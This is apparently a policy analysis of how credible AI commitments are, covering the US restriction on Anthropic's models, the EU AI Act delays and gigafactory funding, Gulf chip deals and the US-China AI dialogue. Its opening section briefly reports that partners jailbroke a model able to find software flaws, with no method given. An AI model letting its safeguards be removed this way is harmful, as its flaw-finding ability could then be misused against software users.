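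In June 2026, the administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that this undermined the export program. Foreign buyers who rely on an American model must now consider that Washington may cut them off without warning. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, called the decision "another wake-up call" for Europe.

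The government had a security reason for the restriction. The Wilson Center reports that the government acted after Anthropic's partners found ways to jailbreak the model, and describes the restriction as temporary. A model that can find software flaws is much more dangerous if users can remove its safeguards. Officials also had few other tools. Their June 2 order had ruled out licensing, but export-control law let them act against foreign users immediately. This may explain why the restriction targeted foreign users, even though an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

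Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the episode with Edward Snowden's leaks that year about American surveillance. President Obama tried to reassure Americans by saying that one surveillance program did not apply to US citizens. People in other countries concluded that it applied to them, and some began looking for alternatives to American technology.

The evidence that the restriction damaged exports is less clear than Kerry's title suggests. He cites about 135 government-funded AI projects aimed at greater independence in 46 countries, but many began before June. Apart from the restriction, the program was also far from complete, since by late August Commerce had named no priority packages and no lender had announced financing for one. Thirty-five countries also signed a statement on AI at the June summit of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain partnership. Governments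 may dislike depending on Washington but still prefer it to the alternatives.

The restriction gave other countries evidence of how Washington would choose when exports and security conflicted. It broke no agreement, because the export program had not yet produced one with a partner country. It also does not show that the offer was insincere, since a government that wanted to export AI might still stop sales of a model it considered unsafe. Other countries can protect themselves by asking for a contract with notice periods and compensation before their hospitals or power grids depend on an American model.

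### The military AI declaration

In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say they will, among other things, review the legality of military AI systems, test them throughout their use, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

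The declaration is addressed to other governments and describes specific conduct, so it looks more like an international commitment than the Action Plan does. But it is not legally binding and has no inspectors. It also required little change from Washington, because the Pentagon already had similar rules. The first version included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the State Department removed that passage before opening a revised text for endorsement in November 2023.

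Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not affect the declaration, which is a separate diplomatic text, and his administration does not appear to have withdrawn from it. But the administration has shown little interest in adding to it. In February 2026 the United States, like China, declined to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain.

Some of the promised conduct has continued under domestic US orders. Klare reports that in a memorandum of June 6, 2026, Trump told national security agencies to speed up their use of AI but also to test and verify their systems. The stated reason was to protect American troops. Foreign governments may benefit from that testing, but Trump or a successor could change the memorandum without consulting them.

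### Congress after the midterm elections

Congress could make parts of this policy more durable. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal programs into law, so a later president could not abolish them by order.

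Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that the process might be slow. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the number of bills is better evidence of what voters want to hear than of what Congress will pass.

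In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the result could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but they do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

Trump will be president until January 2029. The new majority can hold hearings and refuse to fund his orders, but to pass a law it needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A treaty on AI would also need votes from both parties in the Senate. The experts who met in Beijing in 2025 asked more modestly for contacts between the two governments that would "survive political transitions." Congress could help by giving CAISI a permanent legal mandate and a budget for work with foreign counterparts, so that the next president could not end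 it by order alone.

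## European Union: binding law, later delays and announced spending

The European Union's AI Act looks much more durable than an American executive order because no single politician can revoke it. It applies directly in all 27 member states. It can be amended only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a change and both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agree to it.

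A company that uses AI for a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 7 percent is €700 million. The rules also cover foreign developers that sell in the EU, and companies can challenge a fine in court.

The Act is a serious undertaking by most of the tests used so far, with clear authority, deadlines and penalties. But companies owe their duties under it to European regulators, and it does not entitle another government to insist that the EU keep or enforce it. World trade rules let countries complain that a product rule is needlessly restrictive, but they offer little help to a country that thinks an EU rule is too weak.

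### How companies and governments treated the Act

The European Commission hoped the AI Act would give Europe influence abroad. Its page on the law says the Act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally." One way this could happen is the "Brussels effect," in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several.

Developers mostly behaved as though the EU would enforce the Act. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Meta refused, but the law still applies to it. Signing brings only limited legal protection. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only official technical standards create a presumption that a company complies. But several signatories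 already ran many of the tests in the code, so signing may have required little extra work.

Foreign governments' reactions are harder to interpret. South Korea passed its own AI law in December 2024, with special duties for high-impact systems, but a government can borrow an idea from the EU without relying on the EU to keep it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance criticized European regulation (Fortune, 2025). His criticism suggests that the US government expected the rules to affect American companies, though it also suited the administration's campaign against regulation at home.

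### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's most demanding rules cover "high-risk" AI. This category includes systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The first of these rules were due to apply in August 2026.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A European Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. But on November 18 the French and German governments also called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. The next day the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay. (An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once.) American companies and officials had also been complaining about European digital rules, but the demands from inside the EU would probably have led to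 the proposal on their own.

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and other support were ready, or by a final deadline if these were late. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. According to Mondaq, disagreements over regulated products delayed the agreement they had hoped to reach in late April 2026. Parliament approved the agreement on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

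| Rules | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | In force |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI "nudifier" tools and AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | Delayed to December 2, 2027 |
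| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | Delayed to August 2, 2028 |

Lawmakers also put AI in machinery under separate product rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes their reason, which was that applying both laws together might create overlaps. Lawmakers did not suspend any ban or duty that already applied, and the two new bans made the law stricter in places.

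### What the delay shows about tying hands

The Commission's main defense of the delay was that companies lacked technical standards showing them how to comply. It had requested these from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI. Parliament added that a delay would prevent legal uncertainty and leave the law's main provisions intact.

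This is a good argument for some delay but a weaker defense of the EU's planning, since lawmakers had chosen dates that depended on standards nobody had written. It also does not explain the change for machinery, which was made because of overlapping rules.

Critics objected to the omnibus for different reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real," arguing that the EU had only gained time. Rights groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the omnibus because it weakened protections. Rules meant to stop biased systems from rejecting job applicants, for example, will take effect 16 months later than planned.

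The episode is a useful test of whether a law can constrain a government's later choices. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause, then proposed one less than five months later, apparently with few consequences for itself. The companies and governments best placed to punish it had wanted the delay, as had the US government, which had the most reason of any foreign government to care.

The law slowed the reversal. Amending it took just over eight months and a public vote, whereas Trump revoked Biden's AI order with a signature. Lawmakers also used the process to add bans that the Commission had not proposed. A foreign government can expect some warning and a chance to lobby before the EU changes a law like this, but it can't count on the law applying from the original date.

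A delay can also make the next deadline less credible. In an invented example, a company saves €10,000 by waiting if the EU postpones the rules again, and loses €30,000 in rushed work and lost sales if it doesn't. Waiting pays only if the company thinks another delay is more than 75 percent likely. One postponement makes that easier to believe. If many companies wait, they can tell lawmakers in 2027 that industry is not ready, which makes another postponement more likely.

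### Safety rules that do not cover weapons

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, whose governments were unlikely to accept a law that let the EU supervise their weapons.

The exclusion depends on how a system is used. An army can use image-recognition software to pick targets for a drone without following the Act. If it lends the same drone to a civilian rescue service after a flood, the Act applies to that use.

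A foreign government should therefore not read European promises of "safe" or "trustworthy" AI as promises of military restraint. American readers often make the opposite mistake with the Chinese word *anquan*, which they read too narrowly. In 2018 the European Parliament called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but its resolution did not bind any army. To find out what France or Poland has promised about military AI, an analyst has to look at what that country has signed.

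### What auditors found about earlier spending targets

The EU's AI spending announcements have a longer record than the AI Act. In 2024, the European Court of Auditors reported on part of that record, the AI plans that the Commission and member states had agreed in 2018 and 2021. The plans set a target of €20 billion in public and private investment for 2018–2020 and €20 billion a year for the following decade. The Commission aimed to spend €1.5 billion from the EU budget in the first period and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

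The auditors found that the Commission had generally increased its spending on AI research but had not attracted much more private money. It had no proper system for monitoring how the investments performed, and it was unclear how much each member state was supposed to contribute. They cite estimates that the EU's investment gap with the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion.

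Even the spending that the Commission controlled fell short. The EU underspent on AI by €600 million because its main research program started late in 2021, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). It therefore spent about 70 percent of its €2 billion target for 2021 and 2022. A late start is a more innocent explanation than insincerity, but companies waiting for grants would have been without the money in either case.

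### The €200 billion announcement

In Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen launched InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI in Europe. A group of companies and investors called the EU AI Champions Initiative had already pledged €150 billion of this. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* says that the EU could "top up by EUR 50 billion."

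Fortune reported that international investors had "earmarked" the privately pledged money for AI-related opportunities over five years, but earmarking does not oblige them to spend it if the opportunities disappoint. Some of them would presumably have invested in European AI anyway. The same initiative organized the July 2025 letter asking for a pause in the AI Act, so its members contributed to both the Commission's largest figure and the pressure to relax the law.

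Some of the public money was not new either. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), initial funding would come from existing programs, including Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. Member states could add money from the regional development funds they already received. Moving money to AI can be a real change of priorities, but it leaves less for what the programs would otherwise have funded.

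Many readers would have missed this, since Reuters' *EU's AI push to get 50 billion euro boost* (2025) reported that Europe "will invest an additional 50 billion euros." Europe could also reach the €200 billion total announced in Paris just by meeting its older target of €20 billion a year for a decade. The auditors found no EU-wide overview of AI investment, so it would be hard to show how much InvestAI had added.

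Von der Leyen contrasted her plans with €10 billion for "AI factories," smaller computing centers built around public supercomputers, saying "This is not a promise – it is happening right now." A later presentation by the EuroHPC JU, the joint supercomputing body of the EU and national governments, put the investment in 19 AI factories at €2.6 billion. The two figures may cover different things, but an analyst would need to know what each includes before treating the €10 billion as money spent.

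### What has happened to the gigafactories

InvestAI's most concrete part was a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centers for training advanced models. In February 2025, the Commission planned four. By July 30, 2026, when the EuroHPC JU invited bids, the number had risen to seven and the hoped-for investment to €30 billion.

Most of that money is uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the EU's share, and the national figures below are based on the rule that member states must at least match it.

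| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | €1 billion | Committed |
| Member states, first phase | At least €1 billion | Some national budget procedures unfinished |
| Next EU budget | €4 billion | Depends on a budget not yet adopted |
| Member states, later phase | At least €4 billion | Depends on the EU share |
| Private investors | At least €20 billion | Depends on bids and customers |

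The EU has therefore firmly committed €1 billion, which is 5 percent of the €20 billion fund announced in Paris, or about 10 percent with the matching national money. Split evenly over seven sites, the €1 billion is about €143 million each, while the Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion. Yet Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported the full €10 billion of public money as funding the EU was offering.

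The EU also won't pay for construction. It and the member states will promise to buy computing time once a site is running. The EU's share is limited to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, so if the equipment costs €4 billion, the EU would buy up to €680 million of computing time. A contract to buy that time would be a real commitment, because the company that builds the site could sue if the EU refused to pay. Until the parties sign one, the EU can still withdraw with little consequence.

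In October the organizers moved the deadline for bids from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. On November 5 the organizers extended the deadline again, to February 4, 2027, for one of the two groups of sites. The EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says that this was to give all member states time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. This second delay is more informative because it shows that, eighteen months after the Paris announcement, the organizers had invited bids before some governments had approved their share.

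### What "sovereignty" means to each audience

EU officials justify this spending with the word "sovereignty," which can mean that Europeans own and control the technology, or only that the computers are in Europe and subject to European law. The looser meaning makes it easier to satisfy several audiences.

The message to Parliament and voters is independence. In her State of the Union speech to Parliament in September 2025, von der Leyen said "a European AI is essential for our future independence." The case for independence became easier to explain after Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

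National governments get something more tangible. The EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) expects sites in at least seven member states, so many leaders can hope to open one at home. This helps build support among governments, as Putnam's account of win-sets would predict, but fewer, larger sites might be better for training the most advanced models. European companies are offered computing power and a public customer that guarantees some of their income.

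The EU has given Washington a quite different message. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centers. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with the American chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to european.cloud (2026). The gigafactory tender allows large foreign cloud companies to be major customers and exempts the services they sell from some of the sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that these customers are likely to include the same companies whose dominance the policy is meant to reduce.

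A practical reason for the Commission's compromise is that European demand may be too small at first to pay for the sites. But a gigafactory full of American chips would make Europe only partly independent. European developers could train a replacement there if Washington withheld another finished model, but they would still need American permission to buy more chips.

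## Gulf states: investment pledges and access to American chips

The data centers that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building will need American chips, as will Europe's planned gigafactories. The two countries' monarchs can commit state money much faster than the European Commission can. But they face no competitive national elections, so other governments can't assume that voters would punish a ruler for abandoning an AI pledge.

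### Who could punish a broken promise

Both governments promise their citizens skilled work after oil. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy for data and AI set a target of 20,000 specialists by 2030, and the UAE's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 includes training for future jobs. But the first of the UAE strategy's eight objectives is to build a reputation as a destination for AI, which matters more to foreign companies and investors than to citizens.

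The announcements also affect the standing of particular members of the ruling families. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the country's largest AI project. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, in May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. If either company failed, relatives, ministers and the heads of state funds would associate the failure with the man who had backed it.

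This could restrain a leader much as audience costs do, but foreigners would struggle to observe it. Weeks's argument about autocracies requires other governments to see that a leader is at risk, and Gulf ruling families rarely argue in public. Pressure from investors is easier to observe, since they can demand better terms after a project is cancelled. But those demands matter little when the state supplies most of the money and can continue without them.

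American approval is probably the best substitute. The United States decides whether G42 and Humain can buy the most advanced chips, and it can reconsider after seeing how they behave. Losing approval would be a foreign penalty (P in the condition A + P ≥ G), which can make a promise to Washington credible even if the audience cost at home (A) is zero. It doesn't add credibility to promises Washington doesn't care about, such as jobs for Emirati graduates.

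### Can the Gulf states afford their pledges?

In March 2025 the UAE announced a ten-year, $1.4 trillion framework for investment in the United States. Saudi Arabia had promised $600 billion over four years that January, and in November the crown prince told Trump that he would raise it to almost $1 trillion. Only part of this money is for AI. The table compares the pledges with rounded estimates of each country's economy and state funds in 2025. It assumes that the larger Saudi pledge also covers four years.

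| | UAE, $1.4 trillion | Saudi Arabia, $600 billion | Saudi Arabia, $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per year | $140 billion | $150 billion | $250 billion |
| Annual national output | $550 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Yearly pledge as a share of output | 25% | 13% | 21% |
| Assets of the main state funds | $1.7 trillion (Abu Dhabi) | $900 billion | $900 billion |
| Whole pledge as a share of those assets | 82% | 67% | 111% |

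The larger Saudi pledge exceeds everything the kingdom's Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns, and the fund keeps most of its money at home. Saudi Arabia also ran a current account deficit in 2025, meaning it paid more to other countries than it earned from them. To invest more in the United States, it would have to borrow, sell other assets or attract foreign money. The UAE is richer per citizen and has more savings, but $140 billion a year would still be a very large share of its economy.

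The pledges become more plausible if they cover more than new investment. Saudi Arabia's $600 billion pledge included trade, so purchases of American weapons can count. The UAE's ambassador to Washington calls his country's pledge an "investment and economic framework," which is similarly broad.

The UAE's trade minister said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. At an even pace, the UAE would have invested about $187 billion by then. That month, a group including MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, completed its purchase of the American data center operator Aligned at an enterprise value of $40 billion, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* reported (Rahman, 2026). Even if the UAE counted the whole value, including its partners' shares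 and Aligned's debts, the deal would be only about a fifth of $187 billion. The minister may be right, but checking his claim would require a list of investments and a rule for what counts.

Washington can more easily enforce a smaller UAE pledge. When the United States eased controls on chip exports to the UAE in July, the UAE reaffirmed that it would make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). American officials can compare those investments with what the UAE builds at home and withhold chips if the investments fall short.

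### From announced gigawatts to working chips

Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest outside the United States and states that its computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The campus may bring the UAE income and influence, but Emirati developers cannot use it freely.

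The US was slow to let Gulf states buy advanced chips. Gulf officials had expected enough of them to train leading models of their own, but the administration still had to approve each sale, according to Just Security. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that in October 2025 the administration approved sales to the UAE only for American companies, after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal investments.

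G42 and Humain each received approval for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November. Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Its license covered about 6 percent of that number.

Humain wants 3 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain signed two loan agreements worth up to $667 million in total in November 2026. The first, for $293 million, would buy chips for about 25 megawatts, and the second, for $373 million, would pay for grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The two agreements turn just over half of a non-binding framework from January into loans.

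The loans are better evidence than the framework, but the state controls both the lender and the borrower. The economy minister chairs the lender, the National Infrastructure Fund, and the borrower, Humain, belongs to PIF and the state-controlled oil company Aramco. If Humain failed to repay, one part of the Saudi state would lose money to another. The grid connections could also serve factories or homes, so building them commits the kingdom less firmly to AI than buying chips does.

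| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5-gigawatt campus | 3 gigawatts by 2030 |
| Under construction or financed | 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, costing $30 billion | Chips for 25 megawatts; grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt |
| Nvidia chips permitted | Up to 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; no license needed from July 2026 | Up to 35,000 for Humain in November 2025 |
| Planned deliveries | First chips meant for the initial 200 megawatts | About 27,000 Nvidia chips, using up to 84 megawatts, in phases from late 2026 |
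| Completed or running by early December 2026 | Two buildings for the first 200 megawatts | Some systems with AMD chips, serving customers since August |

Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the two Abu Dhabi buildings were complete by December 8. They make up 4 percent of the planned campus, and a finished building may still lack some of its chips. Humain's plan calls for 84 megawatts for 27,000 chips. At that ratio, G42's original 35,000 chips would use only about 109 megawatts, so G42 would need more chips, or customers that bring their own, to fill the buildings.

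The clearest evidence of a working system in Saudi Arabia is TradeArabia's report in *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) that AMD's MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in the Nvidia plan are for an unnamed American customer. A foreign customer can sue or leave if Humain doesn't deliver, which makes that part of the plan more binding than a national target. Saudi Arabia's national AI branding for 2026 can help recruit staff and attract conferences, but it has no such customer and is too vague for anyone to show that the government failed to deliver it.

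### What the war with Iran changed

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Gulf countries that host American forces. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video with a map that purported to show its location. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

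That month's threat came after the UAE's ambassador to Washington had said publicly in March that the $1.4 trillion framework would "stay on track, with plans to accelerate deployment and funding" (The National, 2026). His government had good reason to say so whether or not it intended to follow through, because investors who expected delays might have withdrawn, causing those delays.

Later reporting supports part of his claim. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites six people who said the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. The first phase would continue with better protection, but the government would probably spread the rest across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was "progressing as planned" and that it was continuously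 reviewing the details.

Finishing the first buildings during a war is a stronger signal than starting them in peacetime, because the risks had risen and the UAE had an excuse to stop. It is weaker evidence about the 4 gigawatts planned beyond the Stargate UAE cluster, which will probably move to new sites and may need expensive defenses. That expansion will also need electricity, and the full campus could use as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

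The war also improved the UAE's position in Washington. When the Commerce Department eased export controls in July, it cited the UAE's support for the American campaign, so an analyst can't treat the decision simply as a reward for AI investments or chip safeguards. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

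### Serious investment or prestige?

The main reason to take the Gulf projects seriously is the money already spent. The UAE has finished buildings, bought into American data centers and kept working on the projects while under attack. G42 also removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, and reversing that removal would be expensive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Fortune that he expects the deals with Nvidia to survive the November departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, because they are based on agreements between governments.

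Skeptics can point to the headline figures, which both governments would struggle to raise as new investment. Both also timed major announcements for Trump's visit to the region or the crown prince's visit to Washington. A large promise gave Trump something to show American voters and gave Gulf rulers a reason to ask for chips. The UAE also gains status at home. Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*, presented the July decision as making the country the first Arab nation in a trusted group of American trading partners.

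These readings fit different parts of the same announcements. The first 200 megawatts are real construction, while the $1.4 trillion is closer to an opening offer, and there is no agreed way to count it. Prestige can also help a project last, since a ruler who has attached his name to a data center may keep paying for it after the business case weakens.

Money already spent is much weaker evidence about the security promises, because a government that planned to share American chips with China would also build data centers.

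### Keeping chips away from China

Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. The UAE also promised to prevent diversion, in which chips or access to them reach someone Washington has not approved. Counting chips would reveal smuggling, but it would not show whether a banned customer was renting them over the internet while they stayed in Abu Dhabi.

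G42 uses its Regulated Technology Environment to meet these promises. Approved organizations must follow physical and cybersecurity rules and undergo regular audits, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. The US also has an export control officer in the UAE, and Microsoft obtained audit rights with its investment.

In February 2026 G42 proposed a more ambitious system, a "common operating picture" that would track where chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. The system would use cryptographic records to track chips continuously instead of relying on periodic audits, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). If it works, it could catch smuggling and some forbidden rentals. But a customer might still hide behind an approved company, and American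 officials would need a way to check records that G42's own systems produce.

Official descriptions also differ on how far the work has progressed. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build the system. In April the department said that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). After a summit in June, the UAE Embassy wrote that the framework "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility." The system may have advanced in those months, but the embassy's use of the present tense does not show that American officials can already use it.

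Some American politicians doubt the safeguards. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) cites a Financial Times report on a 2022 US intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that later helped improve Chinese missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory." In a letter, the Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove raised "significant concerns" about diversion and asked whether political influence affected the July decision, citing the Trump family's financial ties to the UAE. Helberg has denied that those ties explain the UAE's access to chips, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

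### Permission that expires

The July rule lets UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. For G42 and Core42, this permission expires on April 6, 2027. They must become American companies by then or apply for a new authorization, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

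An expiry date can make a security promise more credible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that G42 could gain 6 by secretly renting chips to a banned customer but would lose future access to American chips worth 10 if caught. It should keep its promise if it thinks Washington has at least a 60 percent chance (6/10) of catching it. If Washington had already delivered most of the chips, so that G42 had only 4 left to lose, even certain detection would not deter it. Monitoring and gradual deliveries therefore work best together.

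The deterrent also depends on Washington rewarding good behavior. If G42 expected to lose access unless it sold itself to Americans, it would have less reason to follow the security rules. Refusing renewal would also hurt the United States. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* lists export sales, investment and influence over the region's technology as benefits the country gets from the Gulf deals. G42 may therefore doubt that Washington would cut it off for a minor breach.

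American policy could also change for reasons unrelated to G42's conduct. Export-control rules are exempt from the public-comment procedure required for most regulations, so the Commerce Department issued the July rule without it, and a later administration could withdraw the rule just as quickly. Some members of Congress want to add chip-control bills to the annual defense act.

The UAE has not hidden its security promises at home. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026), published in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, covered the tracking system mainly by reporting American praise for it. *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (The National, 2026), from the same newspaper, reports that Emirati officials in Washington promised closer alignment with American technology and standards while preserving their country's "sovereign" decisions. The officials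 thus offered Washington compliance and Emiratis independence in the same sentence. However, both articles are in English, so they are weak evidence of what Arabic-speaking citizens heard.

In its public statement on the July rule, G42 welcomed "a new milestone" and praised the UAE's safeguards, but did not mention the less flattering condition that its own permission for the chips would expire nine months later.

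## Joint AI pledges and what each government told its own public

When two governments make a joint pledge, each usually publishes its own account of the meeting, called a readout. Analysts can treat only the parts that match as mutual promises, but the differences can show what each government wanted its public to hear.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Each time, the two governments gave different accounts of the results.

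### May: a dialogue missing from the American fact sheet

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (May 17, 2026) lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef, but does not mention AI.

Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He was answering a question at a daily briefing. Godwin and Miller rank such comments well below formal government statements, so Beijing did not announce the agreement with its full authority either.

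Trump and Treasury Secretary Bessent had informally confirmed the dialogue, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted. According to *China US Launch AI Dialogue*, Bessent counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three "most important achievements." The other two were the talks on trade and investment, which have their own section in the fact sheet.

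In the fact sheet's full title, officials promise results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry," and a dialogue on AI risks gave these groups nothing comparable to an aircraft order. Officials may also have left the dialogue out because they had not settled the details. The talks did begin in September, so the omission was a poor guide to whether Washington intended to hold them.

Beijing soon also used the agreement to criticize American conduct. In June, *AI for Good* (2026), published in English by People's Daily Online, accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation," and contrasted this behavior with the agreement. The article presented China as the country keeping to the spirit of the agreement, although the agreement contained no promise about how either side would speak of the other's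 industry.

### September: almost the same sentences

Expectations for the first talks were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected officials to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier (most advanced) model. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21, two days before Xi arrived in Washington, that Chinese and US teams had discussed AI during trade consultations.

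Late on September 25, the last day of the visit, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which opens with the words "Delivering for Americans." China published its own list of results the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both documents, and the passages differ in only a few places.

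| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
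| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement mentioned |

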